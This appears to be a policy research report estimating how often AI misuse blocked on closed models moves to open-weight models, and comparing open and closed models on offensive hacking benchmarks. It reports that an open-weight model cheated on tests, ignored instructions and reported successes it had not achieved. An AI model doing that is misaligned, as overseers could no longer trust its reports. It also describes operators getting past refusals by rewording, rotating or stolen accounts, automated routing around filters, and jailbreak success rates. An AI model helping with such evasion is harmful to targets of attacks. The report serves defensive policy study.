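| Case | Attempt on a closed model | Block | Work on an open-weight model | Other reasons for using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI | Yes | Repeated refusals | Self-hosted, after the refusals | Unlikely to explain the move, since he kept using commercial models |
| CopyCop | Yes, for many months | Loss of access in spring 2024, cause unclear | Self-hosted, after the loss of access | Fear of web-hosting blocks, wish for a pro-Russian model |
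| Zhuhai operator | Yes, on OpenAI's models | Refusals and a disabled account | Through DeepSeek's own service, order unknown | Easy access in China, use of DeepSeek in another project |
| LAMEHUG | None known | None known | Through Hugging Face's service | Convenience, probably |

Only the BOSSAI case comes close to passing the whole test. It is enough to show that blocked operators sometimes move to open-weight or self-hosted models, but it involves only one man in Taiwan, so it can't show how often this happens.

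### Data that would settle the matter

The hacking cases, like the one in South Korea, also overrepresent careless attackers. The Zhuhai operator's agent published his home directory, and the BOSSAI server looked at first like a badly configured development machine. A competent team that hosts its own model and secures its servers is much harder to find. Such a team could also use the model more effectively, so the known cases may understate what attackers can do with self-hosted models.

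Logs from attackers' own machines are still the best evidence of individual attackers switching models, because they can cover several models at once. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* uses such logs. A log could show that an operator sent a request to a local model five minutes after a closed model refused it, or that he had been using the local model all along. Talos found that some attackers were fairly successful at avoiding refusals altogether, so they had little reason to leave closed models.

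To estimate *s*, researchers would have to start with the operators that providers block. A provider could take everyone it banned for hacking in a given month and work with security companies to follow their servers, malware and targets for the next six months. Suppose it banned 100 operators, and investigators later found 30 doing the same work on other models, established that 20 had stopped, and lost track of the other 50. The switching share would then be at least 0.3, if none of the missing 50 switched, and at most 0.8, if all of them did. That range is wide, but it would rule out the most extreme claims on both sides. Weighting each operator by the harm they did before the ban would make the estimate more useful.

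A comparison group would help show how many operators switched to open-weight models because they were banned. Suppose that 40 percent of banned operators start using an open-weight model within three months, but so do 25 percent of similar operators whom the provider hasn't yet caught. The bans would then explain only 15 of the 40 percentage points. Providers shouldn't leave criminals alone to run an experiment, but new safeguards often reach one model or group of customers before another. Researchers could compare operators affected earlier with those affected later, provided the groups were otherwise alike.

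To learn whether blocked users move to open-weight models, closed providers would have to compare records with the companies that host those models. Even a small exchange could help with cases that are already public, such as that of the Zhuhai operator. OpenAI knows when it began refusing his requests and when it disabled his account, and DeepSeek presumably knows when he first used its service for attacks. Those dates would show whether OpenAI blocked him before he turned to DeepSeek for attacks.

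## Operators who stay on closed models, and how much blocked crime usually moves

Many operators who are refused or banned try again on a closed model. They reword the request, open another account or use somebody else's. This counts against the claim that nearly all blocked misuse moves to open-weight models. It doesn't show that the blocks work, because an operator who is back on Claude within a week can carry on much as before.

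### The trade in access to closed models

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes state-backed and criminal groups seeking anonymous, high-volume access to the premium versions of closed models. They register accounts in bulk, exploit free trials and pool accounts from several companies, so losing one account does little to disrupt them. One group linked to China used tools that pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts.

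Criminals also steal access. According to Anthropic, thieves take API keys from its customers and sell them through brokers, who often supply resellers of cheap access. A stolen key lets the thief run attacks at the customer's expense and under the customer's name, as affiliates of ShinyHunters did. A French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys during a month of attacks on European political parties, media and think tanks, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

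People may use stolen keys because closed models work better or because they cost less to use. A stolen key lets its user run expensive computing without paying for it, while an open-weight model is free to download but needs hardware or a hosting account. Some of the demand for stolen keys therefore comes from price, and is weak evidence of which model is better.

A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. He never reached it. He already had stolen keys for several providers' models, so price doesn't explain the attacks, and he evidently thought a stronger model was worth a lot of extra work.

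Some operators in China also went out of their way to use closed models. A Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha and including two undergraduates, used Claude to coordinate attacks on roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and the group could easily have used a capable Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that overlapped with known hacking groups and seemed to serve Chinese intelligence interests. Their users wanted help with phishing and scripting, which an open-weight model could presumably have given them. Habit and convenience may keep people on closed models even for work that doesn't need the best model.

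### What operators do after a refusal

A refusal is a much weaker block than a ban, and operators often respond to one by rewording the request. The hacker in Addis Ababa is the best-documented example. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), his logs became available because he had copied his agents onto someone else's server. The owner discovered the intrusion, downloaded his whole working directory and gave it to the researchers at OALABS. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that he used Claude for most of the attacks and OpenAI's Codex only to a limited extent. Both closed models complied when he reworded a request, so he had little reason to look for a third model.

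Cisco Talos describes an equally persistent operator who had less success. He was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, and seems to have already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model wrote the basic tool and then began to object, but he argued with it at length instead of leaving. In another case Talos studied, an attacker gave up on a censored model and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task without objection. That was displacement, probably to an open-weight model, since people usually make uncensored versions by altering public weights.

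Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos research mostly used closed models. That is partly a result of how Talos collected its data. It used the logs that programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini leave on a user's machine, so attackers who had only run local models would have been less likely to be included.

### Operators who used several models

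The case studies Anthropic published in September include several operators who combined models or moved between them. None of the studies documents a ban on Claude leading an operator to move to a self-hosted model.

| Operator | Known block on Claude | Other models used | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform serving virologists | Refusals, then bans in May 2026 | A competitor's model, later more permissive ones | Sent refused requests elsewhere and regained access to Claude within days |
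| Bird-flu researcher | Filters on the stronger Claude models | None known | Worked on older, weaker Claude models |
| Dating-app studio in China | None known before the ban | Text and image models from other providers | Gave each model a separate job |
| Electronic-warfare researcher in China | None known before the ban | Self-hosted model | Ran it alongside Claude |
| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | None known before the ban | Local models | Built the system with Claude and ran it on local models |
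| Political operator in Kenya | None known before the ban | Probably OpenAI's | Came to Anthropic's attention through a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender |

The virology platform comes closest to deliberate displacement. It served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its developers saw that Claude's filters were blocking their customers, so they built a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model. After the bans, they extended the fallback and added a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists meant any harm, and it doesn't say whether the other models had open weights. But an intermediary can evidently automate switching for its customers, who may not notice it.

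The bird-flu researcher also ended up on a different model, but Anthropic could still monitor it. Anthropic thinks the older models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, much less than a stronger model would have. If that is right, *e* was low, although Anthropic is judging how well its own filters worked.

In Mali, Anthropic banned the consultant only after he had used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The intelligence service kept the finished platform, which ran its analysis on local models. BOSSAI's operator divided the work in a similar way, building with commercial models and attacking with local ones. However, an intelligence service has obvious reasons to keep its data in-house, so the Malian case offers little evidence about whether controls caused the choice of local models.

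Except for one distillation case, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos. Many people who can't misuse the strongest model seem to settle for a weaker one from the same company. The evidence is limited, though, because Mythos was available only to selected users and Anthropic had to switch Fable 5 off for part of June.

It can also be hard to tell which model an operator is using. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One user, probably connected to the Chinese military, loaded camera footage of a single person into what he thought was Kimi. A blocked operator who moved to one of these hosted services could have ended up back on Claude without knowing it, which could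 not happen with a self-hosted model.

### Operators who return to the same model

The formula for harm prevented, 1 − *s* × *e*, leaves out operators who get back onto the model that blocked them. Let *r* be the share of blocked campaigns that return in this way, and suppose that they then do as much harm as before. The share of harm prevented becomes:

1 − *r* − *s* × *e*

In a hypothetical case, half of blocked campaigns return, 20 percent switch to another model, and the substitute is half as effective. The block then prevents 40 percent of the harm, while the original formula would have given 90 percent. A low switching share is therefore good news only if the operators who don't switch have stopped.

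Returning to a closed model after being blocked can be easy. The virology platform returned within days. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake news for livestreams rotated through 29 Claude accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator who managed several ChatGPT accounts while developing malware.

These cases also show why *s* has to count operators or campaigns instead of accounts. Suppose a provider bans 29 accounts belonging to one person, who then moves completely to an open-weight model. A researcher who counted each account as an operator would find one switch among 29 and put *s* at about 3 percent, even though the only operator switched.

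Switching to another closed model also helps an operator less than moving to his own hardware, because the second provider can ban him too. Anthropic investigated the Kenyan operator and removed his account after a tip from OpenAI. His posts, which came in batches of 50, praised a government minister and attacked the opposition. If he had run the model on his own computer, no provider could have cut off his access.

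### What closed providers can't count

A closed provider sees only the people who use its models, so even a long list of operators who stayed doesn't show what fraction of all operators stayed. If half of all serious attackers left Claude, Anthropic's next report could still contain dozens of cases, all involving the half that remained.

The largest study of banned users, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), has this problem. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to classify what the users had done, so it leaves out users who revealed little. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33 percent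 in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second.

The increase is weaker evidence against displacement than it first appears. If the most dangerous hackers had been leaving for open-weight models, the remaining ones should have become less dangerous on average. But the share of riskier users can also rise because low-risk users leave. For example, if 33 of 100 banned users are medium-risk or higher, and 41 of the 67 low-risk users move to cheaper models while everyone else stays, the riskier share rises to 33 of 59, or 56 percent. Guru and her co-authors acknowledge that better detection may also explain part of the rise. The study ended about three months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, so it can't show how hackers responded to the open-weight models that worry Saxe and Uren most.

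The study at least shows that hackers kept using Claude for serious work during a year when Anthropic was banning them. Some used it inside networks they had broken into, though only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one machine to another.

Security companies that investigate attacks aren't limited to one provider's customers, but they often can't tell which model the attacker used. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a criminal exploit for a previously unknown flaw and was highly confident, from the style of the code, that an AI model had helped to write it. Google didn't think the model was Gemini, and named no other. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that only Anthropic's own monitoring had detected the model's activity in the GTG-1002 case, and that some independent researchers disputed the account. When investigators recover files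 from an attacker's server, those files can settle such disputes.

### The costs of moving

Moving to a self-hosted model takes money and time at the start. The operator has to pay for processors, deal with the model's refusals, and get the model working with his tools. BOSSAI's operator did all this and still ran short of computing power.

Setting up the software around a model is getting easier. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 80 percent had misused Claude Code. Hackers may therefore depend on Anthropic's software as well as its model, but some people already run DeepSeek's models inside Claude Code. Several of the operators in Anthropic's September report also used free attack frameworks, or tools derived from them. These provide most of the software that an operator would otherwise have to write around a model, so someone who starts with one may have little to rebuild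 when he changes models.

Downloading an uncensored model also carries a risk of malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. The largest campaign had published two uncensored models containing a hidden program that could give the attacker control of a Windows computer. It was evidently aimed at people looking for a model without refusals.

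The scan found hidden code in five of more than three million repositories, or about one in 650,000, so the risk should rarely put anyone off. The risk is presumably higher among uncensored models, which are a small part of the total, and the scan may have missed other kinds of hidden code. But according to Anthropic, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted access to Claude, gave buyers a different model, and used its software to steal their Anthropic logins. A criminal who wants to avoid malware therefore isn't clearly safer buying discounted Claude access than downloading a model.

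Weaker results probably deter operators more than the one-time setup does, and they reduce an operator's income for as long as he uses the substitute. He has to weigh these costs against the cost of repeated bans. Suppose each ban costs him $1,000 in lost work and replacement access, while moving to his own hardware would cost him $20,000 over a year, including the income he loses by using a weaker model. Moving saves him money only if he expects more than 20 bans a year.

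These figures are hypothetical, but they show that *s* changes with circumstances. Stricter enforcement raises it by making it more expensive to return, and cheaper hardware and better open-weight models also raise it. An estimate of *s* from a period when stolen accounts were plentiful would be too low for a period when they were scarce.

### How much crime moves when police or property owners block it

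Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly in street crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, measures such as better locks, lighting or cameras that make a particular crime harder to commit. The evaluations contained 574 observations on displacement, such as checks on whether burglary had risen in nearby streets or whether burglars had changed their methods. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the observations. Diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell somewhere the measure didn't cover, appeared in 27 percent.

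The 26 percent is the share of observations that contained some displacement, whether a few crimes moved or most of them, so it doesn't estimate *s*. Guerette and Bowers got a more useful result from 13 evaluations that let them compare the crime prevented in the protected area with any increase nearby. When crime moved, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction, which means *s* × *e* was usually below 1.

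Their review gives reason to doubt that all blocked crime moves elsewhere. Many offenders commit a crime because it is easy, and some don't look for another opportunity when it stops being easy. A novice who asks a chatbot for malware on impulse may give up if it refuses, but a spy with orders to break into a ministry will probably look for another way.

Online crime moves more readily. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues, 2020) used 133 million Bitcoin transactions from 31 illegal marketplaces to track where users went after 24 unexpected closures, caused by police raids, scams and other events. After every closure, users moved quickly, mostly to the largest remaining market, and total trade recovered. Those who moved had been more active on average than those who didn't.

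If the same is true of AI misuse, the harm-weighted *s* will be higher than the share of operators who switch. The study also had a record that follows the same people across competing services, which AI researchers lack.

DDoS-for-hire services charge a small fee to flood a chosen website or a rival gamer's connection with traffic. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack measurements to study what happened after police acted against these services. Shutting down a single service had only a brief effect, but attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks after a coordinated FBI operation in December 2018 that combined shutdowns with arrests.

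Attacks by customers of the closed services probably fell by more than a third, because other services kept running. If the closed services had accounted for half of all attacks, for example, a one-third fall overall would mean that two-thirds of their attacks disappeared, and *s* × *e* would be about 0.33 for those ten weeks.

Later shutdowns were less successful. Vu, Collier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied two waves of international action that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned under new addresses, typically within a day, but the new addresses attracted 80 to 90 percent less traffic. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent for about six weeks at most. The second wave seems to have achieved very little. This fits Uren's point that the police have to keep repeating shutdowns, though site operators can apparently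 also learn to recover faster.

### Where the comparison fails

Police can shut down a replacement DDoS service, but they can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Displacement to self-hosted models could therefore last longer than displacement between criminal services, and repeated enforcement wouldn't reduce it in the same way.

The dark-web studies may exaggerate how easily operators would switch. A drug buyer whose market closes can open an account on another site and find much the same products, whereas moving from Claude to a model on one's own hardware takes more skill and often means accepting worse results. A market closure also removes every user at once and leaves them nothing to return to. An AI company that bans one account still sells others, so the banned operator can come back under a different identity.

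The benefits of AI controls also don't spread as they do in a neighbourhood. Burglars may avoid the streets around a new camera because they don't know how much it covers, but an operator who runs his own model knows that no provider is watching. Benefits can still spread between closed providers that share information, as happened in Kenya, and to hosts of open-weight models if they share information too.

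### A plausible range for the switching share

Nobody has measured *s* for AI misuse. BOSSAI and the attacker in the Talos logs show that it is above zero. It is unlikely to be close to 1 under present controls, because people buy and sell accounts on closed models, and many operators come back or reword their requests.

When closed models only refuse requests, the share of campaigns that move to open-weight models is probably low, perhaps between 0.05 and 0.3, because so many operators have found that they can persuade a closed model to comply. Bans that keep someone off a model for months should raise the share, plausibly to somewhere between about 0.2 and 0.7. The record of dark-web markets suggests that most active users would look for a substitute, but the cost of self-hosting and the availability of other closed models should keep some of them from moving to open-weight models. These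 ranges are judgements based on a small and unrepresentative set of cases, and the selection problem makes the upper limits particularly uncertain.

Weighted by harm, *s* is probably towards the top of these ranges, and for a state-backed team with its own hardware it could be close to 1. It would also rise if providers got better at keeping banned operators out, so an increase in displacement can be a sign that controls have started to work. Suppose better enforcement cut the return share *r* from 0.5 to 0.1 and raised *s* from 0.2 to 0.5, while *e* stayed at 0.5. More than twice as many campaigns would move to other models, but the share of harm prevented would rise from 40 to 65 percent.

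## How far open-weight models trail in running a whole campaign

An operator who moves to an open-weight model usually ends up with a weaker one. How much this hinders him depends on which closed model he lost access to and what he wants to do. Researchers have measured the gap in detail only for hacking, and their results differ between single tasks and whole attacks.

### How test scores become months

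To express the gap in months, evaluators give open and closed models the same tests, find the closed model that a new open one matches, and count the months between their release dates. For example, GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so if it hacks about as well as a closed model from February, it is four months behind.

CAISI combines several tests using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

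*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, it has a 50 percent chance of solving the task. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which lets it compare models that didn't take exactly the same tests. On its published scale, gaining 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 91 percent. But the method gives each model only one ability score, so it can't represent a model that is good at short tasks and bad at long ones.

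Evaluators also tend to measure the gap when an open model comes out, which is when it is smallest. In June, GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability that closed models had reached in February, so it was four months behind, but anyone still using it in August was six months behind.

Months alone don't show how much ability is missing. Lyptus Research estimates how long a hacking task a model can handle, measured by the time a person would need. According to the technology news site The Decoder, that length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail by about 5.7 months. An open model can then handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. More generally, if open models are *L* months behind and task length doubles every *D* months, the open model manages this fraction of the closed model's task length:

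2^(−*L*/*D*)

With *D* at 5.7, a four-month lag puts open-weight models at 61 percent of the closed models' level, and a seven-month lag puts them at 43 percent. If closed models improved twice as fast, a seven-month lag would put open-weight models at 18 percent.

### Single tasks and a simulated network

AISI's July study used both short and long tests. Each of its 70 narrow tasks calls for a particular skill, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest eight would normally need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

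At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The long test, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

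Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the strongest closed models at hacking.

AISI couldn't tell whether the models stalled because a particular step was too hard or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security research company Irregular, supports the second explanation. Irregular self-hosted GLM-5.2 and found it technically comparable to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on short tasks. But GLM-5.2 solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios, on which those three closed models did better. It often scouted the target or completed an early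 break-in, then failed to build on that progress.

This helps explain why security specialists disagreed about GLM-5.2. Axios reported that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering security flaws. CAISI rated it well below those models. It solved 39 percent of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, compared with 48 percent for Opus 4.8 and 71 percent for GPT-5.5. Graphistry and Semgrep may have been right about the tasks they tested, but those tasks cover only part of a campaign.

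### Kimi K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the same simulated network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had done this before, the two most reliable in six and seven runs out of ten.

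A small difference on each step can produce a large difference over a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, finishing one run in ten would require about 93 percent success on each step, and finishing seven in ten about 99 percent. Two models with those per-step rates would score similarly on a test of single steps. These figures are rough because real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry them. Ten runs also give an imprecise estimate, since one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

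The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which is based on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

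UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack than the simulated one, which has no active defenders or security tools and doesn't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. These conditions probably inflate the weaker models' results most, because those models make more failed attempts. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models in its July study, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

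### GLM-5.3

AISI's study did not determine whether open-weight models would soon match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview showed in April. GLM-5.3, announced in August, came close on at least one part of hacking.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios reports that of the models Z.ai tested, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

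Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete exploits without human help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives the count as 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. The result suited Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had justified withholding Mythos Preview by predicting that others would soon catch up. But the Japanese finding also points to a large improvement.

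If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview, it was less than five months behind. The research group Epoch AI reports a longer lag on its *Open-weight models* page. In October, Epoch's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry put GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. They used an index that combines many hacking benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits.

The two results may be compatible. Epoch AI had found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. An open model that falls just short of Mythos Preview has therefore matched only earlier, weaker closed models, the best of which dated from February. GLM-5.3 could be more than six months behind in time but only slightly behind in ability.

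GLM-5.3 improved less on whole attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in October, Irregular found the model could complete three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models. Counting a scenario as complete after a single success is a generous standard, because an attacker may get only one chance at a target.

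*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model also repeatedly ignored instructions and broke rules in separate tests. This could be a problem for criminals too, because an agent that ignores instructions might alert the victim by touching machines it was told to avoid, or report a success it hasn't achieved.

### The Firefox experiment

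Epoch AI also tested GLM-5.3 against complete, current releases of Firefox, whereas ExploitBench covers only one part of Chrome. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the "patch gap", the period between a developer publishing a fix in its source code and users receiving the update.

GLM-5.3 had only the information available when each version of Firefox came out, and up to 48 hours to find an attack. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time with a web page that could steal a visitor's files. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

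In one case, GLM-5.3 found a fix for a memory error and used the error to read and change memory inside Firefox, though the browser's other protections still blocked access to the visitor's files. The model diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added stages until the attack worked. For the most recent versions of Firefox, it also used an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch reported it.

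This work was fairly long and difficult, so it is evidence against the idea that open models can do only short tasks. But the attack took place in an offline copy that the researchers had built, and they spent more than $100,000 on the whole Firefox project. They spent a similar amount on Google Chrome and never broke into it.

As a rough comparison, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of 18 Firefox patches. GLM-5.3's six out of six isn't a better result, because it could choose among all the fixes in each version and had to exploit only one. Mythos Preview's exploits also let an attacker run code, which is worse for the victim than letting the attacker read files.

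Stronger open models may already exist. Ament and colleagues wrote at the end of October that Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were due in early November, and that early results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at this kind of attack.

### Refusals

Refusals did little to slow any of these models. GLM-5.2 never refused to build an exploit in CAISI's tests, though it still refused most openly malicious requests when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, usually when it involved reverse-engineering a program, but AISI overcame this by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

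Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the test. They never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Epoch's researchers simply described the Firefox work as a security exercise, and no provider refused it, including Z.ai. None of these models had been modified to remove its refusals.

Because of the difference in safeguards, the value of *e* is probably higher than the test scores alone imply. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the closed models without the filters that ordinary customers face, so the published scores compare an open model that will do most hacking tasks with a closed model that few attackers can use in that form. An attacker who has to disguise his requests and replace banned accounts gets less from Claude than he would from the tested version, so he also loses less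 by switching to an open model.

### Cheap repeated attempts

Open-weight models are also cheaper to use, which partly makes up for their weaknesses. AISI estimated costs from the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | Full run on the simulated network | Average narrow task, where both models in a pair always succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 |
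| Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

An attacker could buy 71 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. AISI ran the open models on other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed. An operator who buys processors must also pay for them when they sit idle.

Repeated attempts help only if each has some chance of success. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the simulated network is one in ten, then 12 independent attempts give it a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once, about the same as a single attempt by a model that succeeds seven times in ten. But if V4-Pro gets stuck at the same step every time, making 71 attempts doesn't improve its chances.

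A company that detects the first attempt may also block the next 11. A criminal who doesn't care whom he robs can avoid this by attacking 12 companies once each, but a spy who wants one particular ministry's files can't. Cheap attempts therefore help extortion gangs more than they help intelligence services.

An attacker could also use the money saved to run the model for longer. The Decoder reports that Lyptus found GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 10.5-hour tasks with a budget of ten million tokens, up from 3.1-hour tasks with two million. However, GLM-5.2 still stalled at about step 11 in AISI's test, where it could use up to 100 million tokens.

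### Forces that could narrow or widen the gap

A developer can catch up by distilling a stronger model. Graphistry's researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3.

Distillation may improve hacking less than other skills. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so a developer who collects Claude's answers to train a model will find few useful examples. This could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at building exploits. If so, controls on closed models also hinder criminals who have never used one, because they weaken open models trained on their answers. The evidence is only circumstantial, since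 Moonshot may not have put much work into hacking. Any such benefit may also be temporary, because Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 by having it practise hacking, which didn't require Claude's answers.

Tech Jack Solutions, summarising Epoch AI's research from May, attributes the gap mainly to closed developers' higher spending on computing power. If their spending keeps growing faster than that of open-weight developers, the gap could widen again. So far there is no clear trend. Epoch put the average lag in general ability at about 3 months in October 2025 and at 4 months since January 2026. In hacking, AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, and Epoch's later estimate was 6–7 months. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the apparent rise may not be real.

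Agent frameworks, the software that runs a model through a long task, probably help open models more than closed ones. Long attacks are hard partly because they require keeping track of what has worked and deciding what to do next. A framework can store results, restart a failed step and give the model one small job at a time, as GTG-1002's software did with Claude. The operation then becomes a series of short tasks, where open models are closest to closed ones. GLM-5.3 already works well in a closed company's framework. KrASIA, a business news site, reports that the model, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, ranked second to Fable 5 in an independent test of difficult software projects. Poor design can lose this advantage, as it did for BOSSAI's operator, who had to copy text between his agents by hand.

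Open-weight models trail the best models in existence by more than any of these figures, because closed developers don't release everything they have. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July included an internal OpenAI prototype stronger than anything OpenAI was selling. Unreleased models matter to defenders who get early access, but they don't affect *e*, because a block can't take away a model that an operator could never use.

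### Relative effectiveness by type of campaign

Few operators lose access to the strongest closed model, and many use older ones. The hacker in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. GLM-5.2 has since matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's simulated network, and Irregular rates it close to GPT-5.2. Uren's claim that the hacker could now do the same work with an open-weight model is therefore plausible, at least for GLM-5.2, but probably not for a model small enough to run on a laptop. The GTG-1002 campaign ended two months before Opus 4.5 came out, so by June 2026 a similar group could probably have run much of it with GLM-5.2. For campaigns like these, *e* may now be close to 1.

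It is lower for someone who loses access to one of the best closed models he could realistically get in late 2026. The table gives rough estimates for this case. No experiment has measured *e* directly, and another reasonable person could set most of these limits 0.1 or 0.2 higher or lower.

| Type of campaign | Estimated *e* | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced propaganda | 0.9 to 1 | CopyCop's use of small self-hosted models |
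| Fraud conducted by text | 0.7 to 1 | Short lag in general ability; no direct test |
| Hacking whichever companies are poorly defended | 0.5 to 0.9 | Kimi K3's completed run, the BOSSAI campaign, cheap attempts |
| Long intrusion into a chosen, well-defended target | 0.2 to 0.6 | Results on the simulated network and Irregular's scenarios |

Propaganda is at the top because the difficulty of the work is fixed. Once a model can write a passable local news story, a better model adds little. CopyCop's models had only eight billion parameters. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before, so even operators without much money can now run considerably better models than CopyCop's.

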